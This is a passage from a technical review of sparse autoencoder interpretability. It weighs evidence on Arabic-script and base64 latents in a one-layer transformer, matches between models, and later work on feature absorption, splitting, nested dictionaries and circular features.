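They also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When feature frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%, the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth type recovered 43%. If recovery went strictly in order of frequency, the three weaker types would miss every feature rarer than about 3%, including one as rare as Arabic script (0.13%).

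The 2023 dictionary clearly has a latent that tracks Arabic, so this estimate doesn't apply directly to the one-layer transformer. The artificial features are independent and have random directions, and the experiment didn't include the type of autoencoder used in 2023. The experiment does show that good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

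### Activation evidence and output evidence

These controls mainly weaken arguments based on when latents fire. If Claude or another model can explain a latent's activations, the explanation may describe a pattern in the text that a transformer with random weights would also preserve. Jermyn's blind scoring and the automated tests still show that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but not that training the transformer caused this.

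The proxies for the four latents are stricter than an automated explanation because they apply a fixed rule to tens of millions of tokens. However, none of these studies applied the proxies to a random model. Arabic script makes up 81% of A/1/3450's active tokens, which is good evidence that the latent is specific, but without that comparison the figure's value as evidence about the model is unknown.

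Tests of a latent's output are harder to pass by accident than tests of its activations. If a dictionary for the one-layer transformer were trained with its decoder frozen at random directions, the encoder might still learn to fire one latent almost only on Arabic, which would give an excellent activation histogram. But because the latent's direction is random, its logit weights would have no systematic connection with Arabic. Ablating it would disturb the model's predictions without consistently making Arabic letters less likely, and pinning it would not produce Arabic text. The latent would therefore fail the 2023 output tests, even though an automated explanation of its activations might score highly.

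Causal editing comes closest to challenging that conclusion, because it also changes the model's internal state and measures the effect on the output. But it trains a mask to choose which latents to swap, so it can combine many imperfect latents from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Ablation and pinning in the 2023 study change one latent at a time, and the study compares the effect with a description based on that latent's own activations. Korznikov and colleagues don't report a test of this kind.

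Output tests rule out an arbitrary direction more convincingly than they confirm a particular one. The shuffled model scores 50% on promoted tokens almost automatically because its output weights are random, so a better score mainly shows that a model has learned to make sensible predictions. A soft-frozen latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a real Arabic feature might promote Arabic letters quite well, even though its direction would be 53 degrees off.

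### Median correlations of 0.72 and 0.46

Bricken and colleagues searched B/1 for the best match to every latent in A/1, as they had for the four latents in the case studies. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two transformers' neurons in the same way. The four case-study latents had correlations of 0.85 to 0.92, all above the median for latents.

Latents have some advantage because each has 4,096 candidates to match with, while each neuron has 512. Sampling noise is not a serious concern with 40 million tokens, so the two dictionaries do resemble each other more than the two sets of neurons do.

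Bricken and colleagues don't report the same comparison for two shuffled models, so it is unclear how much of the 0.72 comes from training. A latent for "span" in one shuffled model would fire on almost the same tokens as a latent for "span" in another, giving a correlation near 1 without any learning. Since shuffled models have many single-token latents, their median correlation might be high too.

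Bricken and colleagues' most extreme example of a match that reflects the training text is a pair of latents, A/1/3949 and B/1/3321, with an activation correlation of 0.98. Both fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* that appears in citations such as @pone.0082392, and both predict the full stop that follows. Yet their logit weights are negatively correlated. Only the full stop has a large weight in both models, and the weights for all other tokens look like interference. The latent fires on 0.02% of tokens, from which Bricken and colleagues infer that abbreviations for PLOS journals make up at least one in 10,000 tokens of the Pile. The match shows that both models learned a useful prediction, but the prediction was useful because of the same quirk in their training text.

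### Evidence from less similar models

Nanda's replication used an open-source one-layer model with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, as its activation function. He found that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable, including one for title case and one for the phrase "and I". This shows that the method works outside Anthropic's models, although he doesn't match individual latents with those in A/1 in his summary.

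Nanda's very rare latents are a reason to be careful with recurrence, because something can recur reliably without anyone knowing whether it comes from the model or the method. These latents shared a direction that returned across seeds, which he took as a sign that it belongs to the model. Bricken and colleagues, however, blame the autoencoder's training for their own very rare latents. On one input, 95% of Nanda's rare latents fired together, and when he trained an autoencoder to avoid the shared direction, its rare latents clustered around a new one.

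Bricken and colleagues also compared their latents with earlier findings. Anthropic's SoLU models had neurons for base64, hexadecimal and all-capitals text, and A/0 has latents for all three. Latents for text about Australia, Canada and Africa loosely resemble neurons that other researchers had found in models that process both images and text. Bricken and colleagues found no clear equivalent of those models' emotion neurons. These comparisons cover a wider range of architectures and training data than a comparison of two runs of the same transformer does. However, they rely on similar descriptions instead of measured correlations, and people tend to notice a match more readily than the lack of one.

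Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared latents across models more systematically in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired latents from different models by activation correlation, then asked whether the paired latents were arranged similarly. In one test, they measured the distances between latents' decoder directions within each model and checked whether latents that were far apart in one model had counterparts that were far apart in the other. This works even if the two models use entirely different coordinates.

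The researchers re-paired the same latents at random to estimate the score expected by chance. They report high similarity, relative to this baseline, between the middle layers of several models, including two sizes of Pythia and different versions of Gemma and Llama. They also compared groups of latents for subjects such as emotions against random pairings within the group and random groups of the same size.

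Random pairing is a good control for whether the similarity depends on matching the right latents, but it can't show where the similarity comes from. Lan and colleagues needed models with the same tokenizer, so most of their pairs come from the same family and probably saw much of the same text. They also kept only pairs whose strongest activations shared a word, and removed pairs that responded to punctuation, line breaks or padding, which raised the scores. If two words appear in similar contexts throughout the training text, two competent models will probably give them similar directions, and the arrangement of the latents will then reflect the language as well as the models.

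### Different seeds on the same activations

A simpler comparison trains autoencoders on the same transformer's activations and changes only the autoencoder's seed, so any differences between the dictionaries must come from the autoencoder. Lan and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, among work showing that autoencoders share many latents but also learn a notable percentage specific to one run.

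Bricken and colleagues suggest that poor matches come from different splits or from real differences between the transformers. Some of the mismatch behind the median correlation of 0.72 could therefore also come from variation between autoencoder runs. Training a second dictionary on transformer A and comparing it with the first would measure this variation. If the median correlation between those two dictionaries were also 0.72, there would be no sign that the transformers differ. If it were 0.95, most of the original mismatch would have to come from the transformers.

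Korznikov and colleagues offer a possible reason why autoencoders trained from different seeds learn different dictionaries: the latents may stay close to their random starting directions. In one of their autoencoders, the explained variance had already reached 0.82 after 10% of training, but the latents' cosine similarities with their starting directions were still concentrated around 0.8.

This may be less of a problem for A/1, which has one eighteenth as many latents as the Gemma dictionaries and trained on 16 times as many vectors. Its latents therefore had more opportunity to move away from their random starting points. The four latents also have close matches in B/1, which would be hard to explain if their activation patterns depended mainly on those starting points. Chance is a smaller concern for these four than the possibility that the matches reflect the text and training method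 both runs shared.

### Two models with the same training text

A match between two models' latents is strong evidence of a shared learned feature only if it would be unlikely without one. Suppose two models would yield matching Arabic latents 95% of the time if both had learned such a feature, and 90% of the time from the text's patterns alone. A match would then multiply the odds of a shared learned feature by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the text alone produced a match only 5% of the time, it would multiply the odds by 19. These percentages are invented, but comparing dictionaries from two shuffled models could give a real estimate of how often the text alone produces a match.

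Recurrence is more informative for a latent that is unlikely to appear in a dictionary trained on a random model. A latent that separates base64 encoding text from other base64 is a better candidate than an Arabic-script latent, because no small set of characters marks the difference. However, the reported match in B/1 is for the general base64 latent, not for A/1/1544, the latent for base64 that encodes text.

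A stronger test would be to remove all DNA sequences from the Pile, train a new transformer on the rest, and run both it and the original on text that includes DNA. If dictionaries for both transformers contained matching DNA latents, the activations alone would not show that either model had learned anything about DNA. The logit weights should still differ, because only the original would have been trained to predict AGT and GCC as likely next tokens in DNA.

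## How later work reinterpreted gaps and splitting, 2024 to 2026

The Arabic-script latent is inactive on the prefix "al-", where A/1/3134 fires. Bricken and colleagues interpreted this gap as latents working together. The base64 latent is inactive on single digits, where A/1/2364 fires, and they interpreted this as a larger dictionary describing base64 at a finer resolution. Since 2024, several groups have argued that the sparsity penalty alone can produce gaps and splits like these, regardless of which units the model uses.

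### The word "short" and the letter S

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied first letters, which can be checked for any word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by a few solved examples, and recorded the model's activations on the word. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters, then looked in published dictionaries for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe. No dictionary's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. When few latents were active per token, the first-letter latents tended to miss words that began with their letter but rarely activated on other words. When many were active, they tended to catch more of the right words but also activated on more of the wrong ones.

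Latent 6510, from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3, seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (which the 2023 study calls specificity and sensitivity), is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

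Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. To measure the effect of removing a latent, Chanin and colleagues took the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the others. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 review by Shi, Li and colleagues, removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues first took the S direction out of latent 1085, removing the rest of it no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore used the information that "short" starts with S, but the dictionary had assigned it to the latent for the word.

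They call this absorption and distinguish it from a harmless kind of splitting. In a dictionary for layer 0, for example, one latent fires on words that start with a lower-case l and another on words that start with a capital L. Anyone who wants to detect the letter in either case can find both latents and combine them. The gap at "short" is worse because nothing about latent 6510 would lead a reader to expect it.

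To count cases of absorption, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of the letter's main latents were inactive. Such a word counted if one other latent, pointing at least slightly along the probe's direction, had a much larger ablation effect than the rest. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including some they had trained on Llama and Qwen models. The average rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity, to a maximum of about 35%.

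Chanin and colleagues think 35% is an underestimate, since the count omits cases where several latents share the absorbed information or the general latent fires weakly. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that the thresholds were set by hand, that there is no estimate of false positives, and that the tests on trained models cover only first-letter spelling. The experiment on "short" is strong evidence that absorption happens, but 35% may be a poor guide to how often it happens to latents for scripts or codes.

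### Why the penalty favours a gap

Every "al-" in Arabic script is Arabic, but most Arabic isn't "al-". Suppose that the neurons' activity is **a** on an ordinary Arabic token and **a** + **b** on "al-", where **a** and **b** have length 1 and are at right angles. A dictionary with two latents can represent this in at least two ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the general latent | **a** | **a** |
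| Direction of the narrow latent | **b** | (**a** + **b**)/√2 |
| Activations on ordinary Arabic | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "al-" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Sum of activations on "al-" | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly, so their losses differ only in the L1 penalty, which is lower for the dictionary with absorption. An encoder direction of **a** − **b** for the general latent is enough to produce the gap, since it gives 1 on an ordinary Arabic token and 1 − 1 = 0 on "al-".

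The dictionary can also get there gradually. If the narrow latent takes over a fraction δ of the general latent's work on "al-", the sum of activations is:

```
(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

δ = 0:     2.00
δ = 0.5:   1.62
δ = 1:     1.41
```

The sum falls steadily as the gap widens from 0 to 1, so training that starts with two separate latents can reduce the loss at every step by widening the gap. Chanin and colleagues prove a version in which the narrow latent's decoder column can grow longer, and the sum falls from 2 to 1. If every column's length is fixed at 1, as in the 2023 study, the sum still falls, but by less.

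This saving recurs at every "al-" in the text, and "al-" is very common in Arabic. Gaps should therefore be most worthwhile at common special cases that have their own latent.

Shi and colleagues note that the proof compares dictionaries within one family, under idealised conditions such as features of equal strength at right angles to each other. It doesn't show that the best dictionary overall has a gap. Experiments with artificial data partly make up for this. Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary of four latents on four known features, and it recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with a second, more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the narrower feature was present.

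When the general feature varied in strength, the gap was only partial. With the narrow feature present at strength 1, the general latent's activation was 0.22 when the general feature's strength was 1, 0.12 when it was 0.9, and 0 when it was 0.75. An absorbed latent may therefore still fire weakly sometimes.

### "Al-" and the single digits as absorption

The gap at "al-" closely resembles the one at "short". A/1/3134 fires in place of the broader latent on a single prefix, just as latent 1085 does on a single word. If this is absorption, the model represents "al-" as Arabic like any other Arabic token, but the dictionary doesn't show this because A/1/3134 accounts for the whole response.

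Absorption could also explain the base64 digit latent, A/1/2364. Its direction would then combine a general base64 component with one specific to lone digits, and its logit weights would be the sum of the two effects. Bricken and colleagues found something close to this: A/1/2364 promotes largely the same tokens as A/1/2357 but has much lower weights for digits. The finding that best supports a real split is therefore also expected under absorption. The two readings differ on whether the model's response to a base64 digit contains the same general component as its response to base64 letters.

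A general latent that promoted new letters on the first half of a split letter would make the predictions worse, so the gap there can be explained without absorption. Absorption could also produce this gap, because `\xd8` nearly always belongs to Arabic script and `\xd7` to Hebrew. For Hebrew, absorption remains a possible cause of the misses that `\xd7` can't explain.

A/1 has only one DNA latent, A/1/2937, so no narrower DNA latent could have absorbed some of its activations. If the dictionary with 16,384 latents has several DNA latents, absorption should make the most general one miss more DNA than A/1/2937 does.

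The simplest test would use the neuron activations directly. Researchers could subtract the average activations on other text from the average on ordinary Arabic tokens, then measure how much of this difference is present on "al-". If absorption is the explanation, the difference should be present at nearly full strength. They could then split A/1/3134's direction into a part along A/1/3450's direction and a remainder, and calculate the logit weights of each. If the first part accounts for most of the increase in Arabic-letter logits, the case would match latent 1085. A high cosine similarity between the two directions wouldn't be enough to show this, because any two latents that promote Arabic letters should have similar directions.

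The rare exceptions could also help show whether "al-" has an Arabic component. If it does, A/1/3450 should sometimes fire weakly on "al-", mainly where that component is unusually strong, as in the experiment with varying strengths. Otherwise, these weak activations should be absent or unrelated to any Arabic component.

Comparing dictionary sizes is less conclusive. If the Arabic latent in the 512-latent dictionary fires on "al-", the gap must come from the choice of dictionary, since the transformer is the same. But the smaller dictionary could also be wrong. Shi and colleagues describe the opposite error, hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features to reduce its reconstruction error. A/0/45, which seems to fire on all base64, could be one of the model's features or several merged together.

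### Two features as three latents

A penalty on activity can also create latents for combinations that the model doesn't treat as units. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) shows this with two features, A and B, each either present or absent. Two latents are enough to reconstruct every case, because when both features are present, both latents fire and their directions add. A larger dictionary can instead use three latents, for A alone, B alone, and both, so that no two fire together.

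The three-latent version reconstructs the activations equally well. If p_A, p_B and p_AB are the probabilities of A, B and both occurring, the average number of active latents falls from p_A + p_B to p_A + p_B − p_AB. This is a reduction whenever the two features ever occur together, even by coincidence. If a dictionary has latents to spare, optimising for fewer active latents will always favour this split.

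Ayonrinde and colleagues propose judging a dictionary by its description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the latents' activations. A latent that is on with probability p needs an average of H(p) bits per token:

```
H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

two latents:     H(p_A) + H(p_B)
three latents:   H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB)
```

For example, suppose that A and B are each present on 10% of tokens:

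| Tokens with both | Correlation of A and B | Active latents, two or three in the dictionary | Bits, two or three in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.20 or 0.19 | 0.938 or 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.20 or 0.15 | 0.938 or 0.859 |

When A and B are independent, the split reduces activity but lengthens the description, so this criterion rejects it. When they are strongly correlated, the combination is common enough to justify its own latent. With these frequencies, the split starts to shorten the description at a correlation of about 0.16.

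The base64 latents fit this pattern well. If A is base64 and B is a lone digit, which can also occur in a price or a date, the three exclusive latents would respond to base64 without lone digits, lone digits in base64, and lone digits elsewhere. The first two descriptions fit A/1/2357 and A/1/2364. A latent in A/1 that fires on lone digits everywhere except in base64 would support this reading. The absence of such a latent would be only weak evidence against it, since the model may handle ordinary digits without its MLP.

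Ayonrinde and colleagues also count the dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts as undesirable splitting. Bricken and colleagues had defended them because each predicts different next tokens. Description length can't settle this disagreement because it depends only on how often latents fire, not on their effect on the output.

Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues generated data from two clusters in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of features was known to be two. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and penalty than the best dictionary of two latents, over a wide range of penalty strengths. Continued splitting in larger dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that a model has more features left to find.

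### Novel latents and compounds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether each latent in a larger dictionary is a narrower version of one in a smaller dictionary, as it should be if the larger dictionary only shows the same features at a finer resolution. They used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small. By "canonical" they mean a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They cite the base64 split as one reason to doubt that dictionaries find such a set.

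Researchers added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell when a latent supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose when it duplicated something already represented. Latents that had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with everything in the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error, so the researchers used that threshold to separate novel latents from refinements.

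Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding all of them reduced the error by almost 10%. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with it. So a small dictionary can leave out some features entirely, as well as represent others coarsely.

Some of the refinements resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary instead of one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents and activate two for each object, while a larger one can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate one. The larger dictionary is sparser but has no separate latents for blue and square.

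To look for such compounds, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary instead of on a model's activations. It had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. The direction of a latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of the parts and five candidate latents, it picked the original 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled latents from ordinary dictionaries of about the same size as the second autoencoder.

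These results count against the idea that every latent in a large dictionary is a basic unit, but they are weaker evidence about the model. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. Shi and colleagues point out that Leask and colleagues didn't test whether the parts are active in the model or change its behaviour. A model could have a real unit for Einstein whose direction overlaps with those for Germany and science only because all three make similar words more likely. Leask and colleagues say their methods don't identify canonical units, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

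The second autoencoder could just as easily be trained on the 16,384 directions from 2023. If most of the base64 latents shared one large component, A/0/45 would look more like a unit that the bigger dictionaries had split among several latents. But the shared component could come from the tokens those latents all promote, so this interpretation would need support from an intervention.

### Nested dictionaries

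In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tried to keep general and narrow latents in one dictionary. They put the latents in a fixed order and trained nested groups of them, from the first few up to the whole dictionary, to reconstruct the activations. Each group had to do this using only its own latents, and the loss added up all the groups' reconstruction errors.

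This penalizes gaps in early latents. Suppose the smallest nested dictionary contains the general Arabic latent but not the "al-" latent. On "al-", where the activity is **a** + **b**, the small dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the general latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. The "al-" latent can't reduce this error, because this part of the loss excludes it. Absorption still reduces the sum of activations, but it now increases the reconstruction error.

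On artificial data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary autoencoder's general latents stopped firing when narrower ones fired. The nested version kept its general latents active and recovered nearly the correct directions. Bussmann and colleagues also found a natural example in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own latent.

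Bussmann and colleagues report that on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, nested dictionaries had significantly less absorption than ordinary ones but slightly worse reconstruction. The nested dictionaries' latents also overlapped less in direction. This is good evidence that many gaps come from the training objective, because changing the objective reduces them while the model stays the same.

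Nested dictionaries also have drawbacks. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) compared them with ordinary dictionaries pruned of their least important latents. The nested dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but the pruned ones were more interpretable. The smallest nested dictionary is also narrow by design, so it may merge correlated features, as in hedging.

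Shi and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that nesting imposes a hierarchy without showing that the model uses one. A nested dictionary trained on transformer A would probably contain an Arabic latent that fires on "al-". This would confirm that such a latent is possible, but not that the model has a general feature for Arabic, because nesting favours general latents either way.

### Months on a circle

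The explanations so far assume that each feature is a single direction. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue that splitting can also occur because some features have several dimensions. In the language model Mistral 7B, for example, the activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts.

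Two coordinates can describe any point on a circle exactly, but one latent can describe only points along its own direction. Suppose that a dictionary may use just one latent at a time for a circle of radius 1. With 12 evenly spaced directions, no point is more than 15 degrees from the nearest, and the largest error is sin 15°, or about 0.26. Halving the error takes about 24 directions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version, in which a feature has d dimensions, at most k latents may be active for it, and k is smaller than d:

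```
number of directions  ≥  C × (size of the feature / allowed error)^((d − k)/k)
```

The constant C doesn't depend on the allowed error. For a circle and one active latent, the exponent is 1. For a five-dimensional feature it would be 4, so halving the error would multiply this lower limit by 16. This kind of splitting can continue indefinitely, because a larger dictionary can always cover the same surface with smaller pieces.

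Dalili and Mahdavi show that the L1 penalty favours extra directions even when enough latents can be active at once to use ordinary coordinates and avoid the problem. As with properties that often occur together, one latent pointing straight at the input has a smaller total activation than two latents at right angles that add up to it. Their result applies to L1 penalties like the one in the 2023 study, but not to newer autoencoders that limit the number of active latents directly. It also assumes that the activations are optimal for every input, which the simple encoder from 2023 doesn't guarantee.

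In Mistral 7B, an ordinary dictionary represents the months mainly with 12 latents. Dalili and Mahdavi designed an autoencoder whose units are small groups of directions. It represents the months mainly with two groups, one of which contains the complete ring of months. In their experiments, this design reduced absorption but worsened reconstruction.

It is less clear that the ring is a single feature of the model. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Engels and colleagues in which transplanting only the circular part of the activations had most of the effect of transplanting the whole layer. This shows that the ring carries the relevant information, but not that the model computes with it as a ring. Prieto and colleagues produced a similar ring by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into fewer dimensions. If the model's ring arises in this way, a dictionary with one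 latent for each month would be correct.

Latents covering a surface are an unlikely explanation for the split between letters and digits in base64, because a token either is a single digit or isn't. This explanation is more plausible for the many base64 latents in the 16,384-latent dictionary, if base64 activity varies smoothly with something like how random the encoded data looks. Neighbouring latents would then fire on overlapping sets of strings, and their predictions would differ only gradually.

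### Splits with and without effects of their own

These objections weaken the 2023 interpretation of the digit latent less than they weaken the general idea of a finer resolution. The split between letters and digits reflects a real difference in what the model predicts, because the two latents' logit weights differ in exactly the way the tokenizer's rules require. Those weights played no part in the autoencoder's training, so the pressure to reduce its penalty would not by itself explain the match.

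Such a difference shows that the distinction affects the output, but not that the model has a separate unit for the narrow case. The effects of base64 and of a lone digit might add up. Latents for "the" in physics are better candidates for separate units, because their predictions are probably sharper than the combined effects of "the" and a physics context. If two latents make the same predictions at the same strength, the split is evidence about the dictionary and perhaps the text, but not about a distinction the model uses at this point.

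| Split | Difference in predictions | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| First halves of Arabic and Hebrew letters, and other text in the script | one completes a letter, the other begins one | the model does two different jobs |
| Mathematical and scientific subjects | different technical words | the narrower latents carry useful detail |
| Letters and digits in base64 | much lower weights for digits | a real distinction, perhaps the sum of two general effects |
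| "Al-" and other Arabic | not reported | absorption is a strong candidate |
| Base64 that encodes text, and other base64 | not reported in detail | open |
| The many base64 latents in A/2 | not reported | open, and possibly pieces of one surface |

Researchers could use a swap to measure all the missing entries in the same way. Wherever the narrow latent fires, they would replace its contribution to the neurons with an equally large one along the broader latent's direction, then record how the model's loss changes. For digits in random base64, the loss on the next token should rise by up to about 0.17, which is how much ruling out another single digit lowers it. The rise should be smaller if other parts of the model already rule digits out. If two latents only divide up the same prediction, the loss should hardly change.
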